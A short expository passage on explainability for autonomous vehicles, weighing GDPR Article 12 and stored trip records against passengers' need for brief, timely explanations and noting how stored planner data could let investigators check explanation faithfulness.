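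Omeiza and colleagues cite Article 12 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, among the transparency rules that explanations could help vehicles meet. The article covers how organisations tell people about the use of their personal data. It might help a passenger who wants to know what the cabin cameras recorded, but it is a weak basis for demanding the reason for a lane change.

Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a car could continuously store its actions and explanations for analysis after a trip or a crash, even though passengers do not need to hear them all. An investigator has time to study a long record and wants the sensor data, the rejected plans and the exact timing, whereas a passenger wants a short sentence naming one or two objects, preferably at once. A law that requires such records therefore does not ensure that passengers get an explanation.

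The two could still share a source. If the car stored the planner's alternatives and the removal scores behind each explanation, an investigator could later check whether the sentence the passenger heard was faithful. The sentence alone would not be enough for that check.
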